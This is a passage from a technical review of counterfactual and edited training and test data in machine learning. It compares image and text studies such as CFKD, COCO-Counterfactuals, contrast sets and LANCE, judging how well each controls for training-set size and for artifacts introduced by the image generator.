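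Bender and colleagues tested several teachers, which accept or reject edits, on simple synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is spurious. A person, a model trained on data without the spurious link, and a program that compared the amount of pixel change inside and outside a mask of the relevant region all improved the classifier. A teacher that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced it to chance. The teacher's judgement therefore mattered, not just the extra images, at least on a task where any observer can see the right answer, whereas judging follicle images requires someone who can count cell layers.

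One result seems to contradict the need for true labels. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) builds on earlier work in which networks learned from images altered to fool a classifier and labelled with the class it wrongly chose. The paper used more realistic alterations, and on Waterbirds its classifiers did better than ordinarily trained ones on the worst combination of bird and background. Perhaps the alterations included enough of the new class's real features to make the labels partly true. Because the labels are systematic rather than random, the network can also learn whatever the alterations have in common.

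Label-preserving edits also need checking. A paste that cuts off a bird's bill, or an infilled background that still contains a faint bird, breaks the assumption behind the swap. *Peel, Don't Whack* identifies partial coverage and imperfect checking of such edits as the two gaps between the theory of invariance and practice. It notes that earlier work had not analysed how these errors affect a classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

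## Image experiments held to the same controls

The linear model's predictions need checking against networks trained on real images. How far an image study can be compared with the text results depends on whether its edits flip or preserve the label, whether it includes a same-size control, how many features the edits change, and whether its test data come from a naturally different source or were built to match the edits. Some of the earliest image work started from the 2019 text datasets.

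### A loss computed from pairs

Kaushik and colleagues mixed the seeds and edits for training, so their classifiers learned without information about which examples were paired. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, argue that this discards useful information. They add a loss term that depends on the difference between the two examples in a counterfactual pair.

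A network's gradient with respect to its input is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving how fast the output rises as that feature increases. Call this list $g$. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ form a pair, the difference $\hat g = x_j - x_i$ is the change that should move the output from one label to the other. The extra term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot \hat g}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \hat g\rVert}$$

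This loss term is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. A gradient points towards a higher output, so the difference must run from the example without the label to the one with it, though the formula leaves this implicit. Training minimises the usual loss plus this term times a chosen weight, and needs two extra backward passes per batch.

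In the four-feature bird example, the classifiers are linear, so each one's gradient is its list of weights. If the editor changes both shape and markings, the difference points in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the same as the ideal classifier's weights, so the ideal classifier's loss on this term is 0. A classifier trained without edits has a loss of 0.29. But if the editor changes only the shape, a classifier that ignores the markings has a loss of 0, while the ideal one has a loss of 0.4. The term therefore strengthens the effect of the edits, including the harm from narrow ones.

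For images, Teney and colleagues used COCO, a set of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. A classifier had to list every kind present, and could partly rely on which objects tend to appear together, such as bicycles and people. Agarwal and co-authors had already used a network to erase selected objects from these photographs and fill the gaps. Erasing an object correctly flips its label in this task, because a picture without its surfboard is a normal example of "no surfboard".

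The training set had 323,116 images, counting originals and edits. The test set had 3,361 originals and as many edited images, including a "hard" subset of 614 edited images whose combination of objects never occurs in training. Scores are mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't, averaged over the 80 kinds of object.

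| Training | Original images | Edited images | Hard edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 71.8 | 58.1 | 54.8 |
| Originals and edits | 72.1 | 64.0 | 56.0 |
| The same, with the gradient term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| The same, with the gradient term on random pairs | 71.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |

Adding the edits raised the score by 5.9 points on edited images but by only 0.3 on originals and 1.2 on the hard images, which best test whether a classifier has stopped relying on co-occurring objects. The same kind of network filled the gaps in both the training and test images, so part of the 5.9-point gain could come from recognising the filling. The experiment has no control with a training set of the same size, and the paper says that an improvement from additional data is not surprising.

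The random-pair experiment is a better control, but only for the gradient term. When the researchers computed the term from unrelated images, its benefit disappeared, so the pairing does carry information. With the original pairs, the benefit is about 1 to 2 points on all three tests.

They ran the same comparison on the 2019 film reviews, with a simple classifier that averages the vectors of a review's first 32 words or punctuation marks.

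| Training | Ordinary reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 82.6% | 55.3% | 78.6% | 61.0% | 82.8% |
| Originals and edits | 82.0% | 88.7% | 80.8% | 63.1% | 87.4% |
| The same, with the gradient term | 83.8% | 91.2% | 81.6% | 65.4% | 88.8% |

Here the gradient term added 0.8 to 2.3 points on the outside sources. A further experiment did include a same-size control. In it, the edited data beat the same number of original reviews, and the gradient term increased the lead. Random pairs reduced the classifier to roughly chance on ordinary reviews, presumably because the term's weight of 20 in this experiment overwhelmed the labels.

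On sentence pairs, the edits lowered MNLI accuracy from 46.0% to 42.4%, and the gradient term raised it to 46.8%. That is 0.8 points higher than with the original pairs alone, with a much larger training set. The NLI result agrees with what Huang and colleagues found later that year.

A third application, answering questions about pictures, gave less convincing results. Teney and colleagues hid the image regions that people had looked at when answering a question, and marked every answer to the altered picture as wrong. On a test in which the usual link between a question's first words and its answer no longer holds, the gradient term raised a strong model's accuracy from 46.0% to 46.8%. The whole gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.5%, while accuracy on the other two types of question fell slightly. Teney and colleagues warn in their supplement that scores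 on yes/no questions vary widely and that even a random answerer can do well on them.

Two image studies from 2021 also belong to this early work. Chang and colleagues, who made image pairs by erasing objects and by replacing backgrounds, cite the 2019 text paper. *Counterfactual Generative Networks* found that counterfactual images, which take shape, texture and background from randomly chosen classes, were better training data than images generated one per sample of random noise. The paper suggests that counterfactuals provide "a more stable signal". This comparison supports the method over another use of the same generator, but it doesn't show whether the method is better than adding more photographs.

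### Pictures with one noun changed

*COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) provides the clearest same-size control for edited images. Its method edits text first. A program masks one noun in a COCO caption, such as "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand", and a language model proposes replacements. The program keeps those that leave the caption similar to the original but not nearly identical, then picks the most fluent one, here "toy".

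Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then draws a picture for each caption. If it drew them separately, the two pictures would probably show different children in different rooms. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt makes the second picture reuse the first one's layout, so mainly the object in the child's hand changes. Both pictures, including the seed example, are generated rather than photographed.

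How much layout the two pictures should share depends on the change, so the program drew 100 picture pairs with different settings for each pair of captions. It kept the best pair according to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. The program drew 2.45 million picture pairs from 24,508 caption pairs, and 17,410 of the caption pairs yielded a usable one. That is about 140 picture pairs drawn for each one kept, although no person had to check them.

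Annotators saw each picture with both captions and picked the intended caption for 79% of the pictures generated from original captions and 67% of those generated from edited ones. Le and colleagues suggest that the shared layout makes it harder for the second picture to show everything in its caption.

For the training experiment, they fine-tuned CLIP 25 times on each training set, which contained either real COCO photographs or a mixture of real and generated pictures. They then tested it on sources it hadn't been fine-tuned on. On Flickr30k, the model had to find the right caption for a photograph and the right photograph for a caption. On six other datasets, covering subjects from food to everyday objects, it did ordinary classification.

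| Training pairs | Share generated | Flickr30k, average score | Six classification sets, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP as released) | | 84.13 | 78.36% |
| 13,928 | 0% | 89.06 | 78.85% |
| 13,928 | 50% | 89.05 | 79.46% |
| 34,820 | 60% | 89.53 | 79.20% |
| 41,784 | 67% | 89.41 | 78.80% |

With training sets of the same size, replacing half of the photographs with counterfactual pictures made no difference on Flickr30k. It raised classification accuracy by 0.6 points, about three times the variation between runs. Most of this gain comes from CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 66.7%. On the other five datasets, the differences ranged from −0.1 to 0.5 points. Le and colleagues link the uneven results to how closely the edited caption nouns match the objects in each test set. This looks like another case of edit coverage.

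The study supports the modest claim that a generated counterfactual is about as useful as a photograph, much as Khashabi and colleagues found for edited questions. Le and colleagues consider this a good result because He and co-authors had earlier found generated images only about a fifth as efficient as real ones. But the result doesn't show that the pairing helped, because the study has no control with unpaired generated pictures.

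Adding more counterfactuals to all 13,928 real pairs brought small gains at first and then none. With 27,900 counterfactuals, average classification performance was back to the level reached with real photographs alone. Le and colleagues compare this levelling off with what Joshi and He found for text.

In contrast, training on the counterfactuals improved retrieval on unseen counterfactuals by a relative average of 24.3%. The gap between tests that match the edits and tests from other sources is as wide as it was for BERT.

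Dropping the 27% of pictures that annotators hadn't matched to their captions hardly affected the results. As with the unchecked sentiment edits, moderate label noise did little harm. One limitation is that CLIP both selected the pictures and was trained on them, so the training set favoured pictures that CLIP could already match to their captions.

### Training on the flips that failed

In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a method from Bender and colleagues, a teacher picks out the edited images where the edit changed the classifier's answer but not the true class. CFKD then adds these images to the training set with their original labels.

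The method also needs a stopping rule. Accuracy on ordinary validation images is a poor guide because they contain the same misleading cue as the training images. Bender and colleagues instead generate edits of the validation images and measure the share that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. Once a classifier stops using the cue, changing its answer should require changing the object itself.

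They tested CFKD on five tasks. In Square, the synthetic task described earlier, the background's brightness is misleading. In the second task, a copyright tag in the corner of a face photograph goes with smiling. In the third, blond hair goes with being a woman. In the fourth, the classifier looks for tumours in tissue slides whose appearance depends on the hospital that made them. For each of these four, they used 1,000 images and set the strength of the misleading link to 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the cue always predicts the label. The fifth task uses the follicle images, where the link between size and type occurs naturally.

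Accuracy is the average over four groups: each of the two classes, with and without the misleading cue. A classifier that uses only the cue gets 50%, however rare the exceptions are.

| Method | Square | Smiling | Blond hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 51.3% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| Random edits from a generator (DiffAug) | 54.9% | 63.1% | 72.7% | 55.3% | 65.9% |
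| More weight on the weakest group (GroupDRO) | 61.3% | 56.3% | 73.0% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| Penalty on sensitivity to the cue (RR-ClArC) | 78.6% | 68.7% | 74.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 94.5% | 79.6% | 79.1% | 78.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD had the highest accuracy on every task except tumours, even though GroupDRO and RR-ClArC, unlike CFKD, had labels showing which images contained the cue. But in most of the experiments CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a network trained on a larger dataset without the artificial link, so the classifier benefited, through the teacher's verdicts, from data that the other methods never had.

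None of the comparisons gives the classifier as many extra photographs as CFKD gives it edits. DiffAug comes closest, because it adds images from the same generator without targeting the classifier's mistakes. On three of the five tasks, its accuracy matches the uncorrected classifier's to the last digit. Perhaps the selection step kept the original classifier, in which case we can learn little from these results about what random edits do.

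Bender and colleagues found that a teacher with random verdicts reduced the classifier to chance (on Square, with a weaker link of 0.6), and they conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from the extra data. But the paper attributes the drop to "confusingly labeled samples", so the experiment compares good labels with bad ones and does not control for data size. Such a control would add correctly labelled, unedited images.

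CFKD improved accuracy even when the researchers removed the link between cue and label entirely. They infer that it must be correcting other, unknown misleading cues. But the classifier had only 1,000 training images, so it could also have improved simply from having more of them.

The case for CFKD is strongest when the misleading link is perfect, meaning the training set has no exceptions to it. CFKD still worked there, while two of the competing methods couldn't run because they need exceptions to learn from. More photographs from the same source would have the same link, so a same-size control would probably fail, for the reason Gardner and colleagues gave for biased text. When the link is weaker, the outcome is harder to predict.

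### Faster editors in 2026

CFKD's original image editor, SCE, takes about 50 seconds per edit on a powerful graphics processor. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replaced it with a much faster method. A large, fixed pretrained network turns an image into a list of numbers. The editor changes that list along one direction, such as the one for hair colour, and a generator turns the result back into a picture. A second code, computed from the original image, supplies information the list doesn't contain, such as pose and layout.

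People can name the directions from existing annotations, or an algorithm can find those along which the images vary most. In the January version, the editor reverses an image's position along a direction, or moves it just far enough to reverse the classifier's score. In October, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* stopped the edit at the most extreme value found in real validation images, because fixed step sizes often changed images too little or made them unrealistic.

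Both papers report "Gain", the share of the distance to 100% accuracy that the correction closes:

$$\text{Gain} = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

These are the Gains for a small network trained from scratch, again calculated from accuracy averaged over the four groups. Where a paper reports several runs, the standard deviation is in brackets.

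| Paper and editor | Square | Blond hair | Tumours | Edits per second on Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, SCE | 88.8 | 23.4 | | 0.02 |
| January, new editor | 82.6 | 20.4 | | 64 |
| October, SCE | 90.6 (1.0) | 23.4 | 22.2 | 0.02 |
| October, new editor | 77.0 (2.2) | 35.5 (2.3) | 35.0 (10.0) | 48 |

The new editor was clearly worse than SCE on Square in October, and better on blond hair. The comparison on tumours is uncertain because SCE ran only once and the new editor's results varied by 10 points between runs. The January paper's Gain for blond hair depends on the starting accuracy. One of its tables gives the uncorrected accuracy as 74.3%, so a rise to 78.3% would be a Gain of 15.6. The reported Gain of 20.4 matches a starting accuracy of 72.7%, the figure in the 2025 paper.

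The October experiments used 1,000 edits for each correction, 800 of them for training. On Square, SCE would need about 14 hours to make them and the new editor about 21 seconds. On the larger tissue images, the new editor takes about three seconds per edit, which is still under an hour in total. Checking the edits is then most of the work, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* reduces that too, by having the teacher give one verdict on a collage of edits made along the same direction. On Square this worked as well as judging each edit (a Gain of 80.1 against 79.2). On blond hair the Gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9, because the directions there mix several attributes, which are then accepted or rejected together.

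The paper also tests less artificial cases, including telling crocodiles from lizards in NICO++, a set of photographs in which the whole background is the misleading cue. Correction raised average group accuracy from 57% to 64%, a Gain of 16.3, compared with 10.7 for RR-ClArC and 5.4 for GroupDRO. Penalty-based methods such as RR-ClArC work better when the cue is a small mark, and RR-ClArC reached a Gain of 56.2 on Square.

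Another task uses natural ImageNet photographs with no planted link. The method searched 6,144 directions for ones that change a classifier's decision between freight cars and passenger cars. One such direction corresponded to a view down a railway track. The classifier sometimes labeled such views as freight cars even when they contained no car. The first author judged this direction misleading, and training on edits along it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

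That rise is too small to prove much. The classifier got one of the 28 test images wrong in the group of freight cars with tracks. Correcting that error would raise the four-group average by 0.9 points, slightly more than the reported improvement. The edits were also far from minimal, since many redrew the whole scene.

A task with a planted cue gives better evidence about how the correction works. The researchers filtered the training images so that water jets appeared with fireboats but not with lifeboats. After correction, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. The gain was larger where the missing jet had been misleading the classifier, a pattern that extra data alone wouldn't obviously produce.

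### Edited images against other generated images

A control can also use new images from the same generator, which separates the effect of editing a particular image from the effect of having more generated images. *To do($x$) or not to do($x$)* (2026) makes a similar comparison between counterfactual and newly sampled medical images. The counterfactuals tended to have better image quality, while the new samples were more varied, especially when few of the training images had labels. The paper measures variety by how far apart the images lie in a network's internal representation.

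This image result parallels one from text, where edited SNLI pairs contained fewer distinct word sequences than ordinary pairs. An edit keeps most of its seed's content, so it adds less variety than an independent example, even when it looks better.

*CF-VLM* (2025), which fine-tunes models that combine images and text, compares methods that each add 10,000 image–text pairs to the same 10,000 ordinary ones. The methods include several generators, cropping and flipping, and editing by people, who used Photoshop to change a colour, an object or a relation such as standing or lying down. But people edited only 2,000 pairs, which the researchers resampled to make 10,000, so each pair must appear about five times on average. Sets of the same size can therefore contain very different amounts of information. None of the added sets consists of new, unaltered photographs.

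### Which text results recur

The table compares the main studies that trained classifiers on edited images. A test counts as natural here if its images come from another collection and the researchers did not choose them to contradict the training cue.

| Study | Kind of edit | What the edits change | Same-size control | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues | Label-flipping | Selected objects, erased | For reviews, not for images | Same source, plain or with objects erased |
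| Le and colleagues | Label-flipping | One noun in the caption and picture | Yes, 13,928 pairs | Natural: seven other image collections |
| Bender and colleagues | Label-preserving (failed flips) | Whatever the classifier relies on | No | Same source, balanced over class and cue |
| Bender and Morik | Label-preserving (failed flips) | One direction at a time | No | Same source, balanced over class and cue |
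| *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* | Label-preserving (failed flips) | One or two directions at a time | No | Mostly balanced over class and cue |

The best-supported parallel with text is that edited data help much more on tests that match the edits. Teney and colleagues found this with erased objects, and Le and colleagues with changed nouns. In the CFKD experiments, nearly all the tests weight rare combinations as heavily as common ones, and editing the misleading cue produces exactly those rare combinations. Such tests are a reasonable way to check whether a correction works, but they don't estimate the gain on photographs from a new place, where the cue may be only somewhat less reliable.

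The tie on Flickr30k is the one close counterpart to Huang and colleagues' null result. In both cases, the edits flipped labels and the test data came from another source. The parallel isn't exact, because the small gain on the six classification sets is slightly better than any result in the MNLI comparison.

The image and text results on training-set size partly agree. With more training images, the uncorrected classifier and two of the competing methods improved faster than CFKD but stayed below it. For NLI, ordinary data matched counterfactual data after about 2,000 examples and then did better. An important difference is that the extra images in the CFKD experiment contained the same misleading link, so the classifier could learn less from them.

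Pretraining gave mixed results. On the tumour slides, CFKD raised a small network trained from scratch by 23.4 points, from 55.3% to 78.7%. UNI, a large model pretrained on tissue images, gained only 2.7 points with fine-tuning and 4.6 with a simple classifier on top of the fixed model. This resembles the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, since the pretrained model started higher and had less to correct. But on blond hair, a simple classifier on top of CLIP started at 55.0%, far below the small network's 74.3%, and gained 17.3 points from the January method. Part of that gain may have come from the editor working in the same representation as the classifier. Still, the result shows that pretraining on a huge collection doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore a strong cue in its final training set.

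Poor edits harmed image classifiers too. Bender and colleagues ran CFKD with three other editors in place of SCE. On the tumour slides, one left accuracy unchanged at 55.3%, and the other two lowered it to 50.8% and 48.4%. The style-transfer programs had done similar damage to sentiment classifiers. An editor's effect also varied by task. The one that lowered accuracy to 48.4% on tumours had raised it from 51.4% to 62.1% on smiling.

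The COCO results can't show whether image augmentation avoids the loss of accuracy on ordinary test data that BERT suffered on both reviews and sentence pairs. Scores on original photographs rose by 0.3 points when Teney and colleagues added the edits, but BERT also improved slightly over training on its seeds alone. Its loss appeared only against a same-size control.

Three of the text findings have no counterpart in these experiments. None of the studies trains a classifier on one type of image edit and tests it on another, as Joshi and He did with insertions and word replacements in text, so the main prediction about narrow label-flipping edits remains untested on images here. None compares edited images with ordinary ones at equal cost, as Khashabi and colleagues did for questions. None combines label-preserving edits with a same-size control of real photographs and a naturally different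 test set, the combination most needed to evaluate background swapping.

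## Edited examples as tests

Edited examples seldom work better than ordinary ones as training data, but they are useful as tests if they expose errors that ordinary test data would miss. A classifier that relies on the word "horror" to predict sentiment can do well on ordinary IMDb reviews, but it misclassifies a review when an editor reverses the sentiment and leaves that word in.

Huang and colleagues drew the same distinction between training and testing. They found that training on edited examples had no advantage over ordinary data on MNLI, and saw "no obvious value" in paying crowdworkers for edits as training data under current procedures. But they argued that edited test sets could keep benchmarks useful for longer once models' scores approach the maximum.

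### Contrast sets and consistency

A *contrast set* is a group of small edits to one test example, most of which change its label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, by Matt Gardner and colleagues, introduced contrast sets and created them for ten language datasets. In most cases, the people who edited a dataset had also built it. They listed the abilities that the task should test, such as following the order of events, and edited test examples to target those abilities.

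The editors did not test their edits on a model, because testing each edit, as Khashabi and colleagues did for BoolQ, would have tailored the set to that model's weaknesses. Contrast sets also differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs edited to change the model's answer without changing the correct answer.

In NLVR2, one of the ten datasets, a model has to decide whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One true sentence describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. Three edits change the sentence to mention cats, three dogs, or dogs of different colours, and a fourth replaces a photograph with a similar one instead. Each edit makes the sentence false. The replacements are real photographs from web searches, so they have no artifacts from an image generator, but they may also differ from the originals in breed, lighting or background.

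*Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. Suppose a model makes three errors on three sets of five items, for an accuracy of 80%. Its consistency is 67% if all three errors fall in one set, and 0% if one falls in each set.

For each task, the researchers trained a model at or near the state of the art on only the original training data. The scores are percentages, but the measure varies by dataset.

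| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: questions that need arithmetic or sorting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: sentences about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
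| MATRES: which of two events came first | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref: questions that need the referent of a pronoun | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English: what a prepositional phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES: applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO: how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. Consistency also helps show what kind of error a model makes. The film reviews come in pairs with opposite labels, so a classifier that gets exactly one of a pair right has predicted the same label for both. BERT got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edits wrong, which adds up to 22.0%, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. It therefore rarely got both reviews in a pair wrong, and in nearly every pair with an error it had predicted the same label for both.

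The pattern is stronger in sentence parsing. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". By the same arithmetic, the parser got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs. The researchers conclude that it mostly chose by the words around the preposition and ignored what came after it. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark.

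### Effort and limits

Most edits took one to three minutes, or about a person-week for 1,000 examples. The film reviews took longer, at about seven minutes per edit (70 hours for 588 edits, including validation). The parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each because few sentences allow the required change. But a test needs far fewer edits than a training set. The ten sets contain between 150 and 994 edits each, compared with 6,664 edited sentence pairs in the 2019 training set.

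Models might score lower on edited examples only because those examples are harder or mislabeled. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 originals and their edits from each of four datasets, with different people editing and answering. They scored lower on the edits, by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref. The model's score dropped 15.1 points on Quoref, so harder or faulty questions could explain a good part of that drop, but they explain almost none of the drop on IMDb.

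A model's failures on a contrast set are informative, but its success proves little because the set contains only some of the possible edits of each example. The model may get all of those right and still fail on others. BERT's 77.8% consistency on film reviews is therefore best read as an upper limit on how reliably it handles small changes to them.

This limit makes narrow edits less of a problem in tests than in training. A classifier trained on narrow edits learns to neglect the robust features that editors left alone, whereas a test with narrow edits leaves those features untested. A test that covers only negation is fine if it is labeled as a test of negation. The researchers recommend recording which ability each edit targets. On DROP, for instance, the model scored 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step but 47.3 on those with a changed order of events.

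The edits used for testing also have to stay out of the training data, because training on edited examples helps most on tests with the same kind of edit, as it did for COCO-Counterfactuals.

### Editing photographs but keeping the label

Many image tests use label-preserving edits, so a classifier passes by giving the same answer as before. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) automates the whole process. One model writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture (such as a painting instead of a photo). Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match. A filter rejects caption edits that are too close in meaning to the correct label, since these might change the label.

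The tests used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. Prabhu and colleagues also had the generator reproduce each photograph without editing it, and tried replacing a random word in the caption.

| Model | Original photographs | Reproduced, no edit | Random word replaced | One chosen aspect changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
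| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Accuracy fell by 4.2 to 8.0 points with the chosen edits but hardly changed when the images were reproduced without edits. Changes to the background affected the models' confidence most. One edit turned the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, and ResNet-50 no longer recognised the sled, perhaps because schnauzers rarely pulled sleds in its training photographs.

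Some of the drop may come from wrong labels. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time. One failed edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". If one image in twenty no longer shows its class, a classifier with 85% accuracy would lose about four points from wrong labels alone, which is nearly all of ConvNeXt's drop. Prabhu and colleagues consider such failures too rare to matter much, but that is hard to establish from 50 images when the drops are this small.

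Researchers building later image tests also had to check their labels. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests ImageNet classifiers on generated images with gradually stronger changes, reports that 1% of its filtered images were out of class in a user study. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, needed more precise edits because segmentation models label every pixel. They change an object's colour, material, size or position, or the whole picture's weather or style, and reuse the original pixel labels. If a colour change spills over an object's outline, those labels become wrong. The researchers call this "edits leakage" and limit it by steering the generator with a mask of the object.

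They also discard poor images and use another segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from scoring. That step makes the test depend on a model again, and it might exclude regions that are difficult but undamaged. Among the 13 models they tested, those that can recognise categories outside a fixed list were no more robust to changes of size and position than those that can't, despite being trained on much more data.

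### Changing the correct answer in an image

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original idea of a contrast set in *CounterCount*. They generated a picture of something familiar, such as a rabbit, then used the same generator to change the number of one part, giving the rabbit four ears. The correct answer to "how many ears?" changes, while the rest of the scene should stay the same. People checked all 554 pairs and regenerated those that failed.

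Sixteen vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The models' two averages imply that their consistency on the pairs was between about 41% and 50%. In 77% of the errors on edited pictures, the model gave the usual number, as if it had recognised a rabbit without counting its ears.

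These results come from models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of them raised accuracy on edited images by an average of 3.8 points. Telling all 16 models that some images were edited raised it by 4.3 points.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, reported an even lower average, 17.05%, for counting tasks that included an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. The two figures don't measure progress between 2025 and 2026, because the earlier test also included chess boards and patterned grids. Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of their counts small so that poor counting would be unlikely to explain errors.

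### Errors caused by the generator

Generator artifacts matter as much in tests as in training, because they can cause errors that look like reliance on a spurious feature. The usual control, which Prabhu and colleagues used, is to pass the original image through the same generator without asking for a change.

This control matters more when the edit has a small effect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object from a photograph to see whether a model's explanation mentions it. On 500 examples, removing the object changed the answer of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, 9.4% of the time. When the researchers told the editor to preserve everything, the answer still changed 3.6% of the time. When the model reasoned before answering, the rates were 13.8% and 8.0%. The removal has an effect of its own, but a test without this control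 would have overstated it.

When a test compares ordinary pictures with edited ones, it also helps to regenerate the ordinary pictures with the same generator that made the edited ones. Otherwise a model might do worse on the edited pictures simply because they are generated. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this by using Gemini to regenerate existing photographs with their labels unchanged.

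Reproduction doesn't reveal whether an edit went wrong. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) outlines the part of the image that should change, such as seagulls to be replaced by pigeons, and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. The object-removal study applied similar filters and kept 35.5% of its candidates from one dataset and 41.1% from the other. In a human audit of 141 examples that passed, 87.9% had a correct edit and description. Vision-language models may be poor substitutes for human checkers, since *EditInspector* (2025) found that the leading models of the time could not assess edits effectively, although newer ones may do better.

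### Do edited tests predict real failures?

A classifier may fail on edited images and still do well in a new hospital, or the reverse. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one make of scanner. They then used a generator to make test X-rays look as if they came from another make, while keeping the patient's anatomy largely the same. They compared how much performance changed on these images with how much it changed on real X-rays from the other make, matched for age group and pneumonia rate.

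Across 18 classifiers, the two changes had a correlation of 0.93. The best of five simple alterations, sharpening the image, reached only 0.30. The correlation was 0.85 for edits that changed the patient's recorded sex and 0.69 for scanner changes in mammograms, where the edited images understated some of the real drops.

The 0.93 correlation does not by itself show that the test can rank individual classifiers. Half of the classifiers moved to a scanner on which performance generally fell, and half to one on which it rose, so a test that only distinguished the two moves would already produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), was 0.49. Separating two groups of nine perfectly while ranking classifiers at random within each group would give about 0.53. So the edited X-rays predicted which change of scanner would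 do harm, but probably not which classifier would be harmed least. For recorded sex, τ was 0.70, which suggests some agreement within the groups.

The generator had learned each scanner's appearance from real images, including images from the scanner it was imitating. Those images didn't need diagnoses, so such a test is cheaper than collecting labelled X-rays, but the generator can't imitate a scanner whose images it wasn't trained on.
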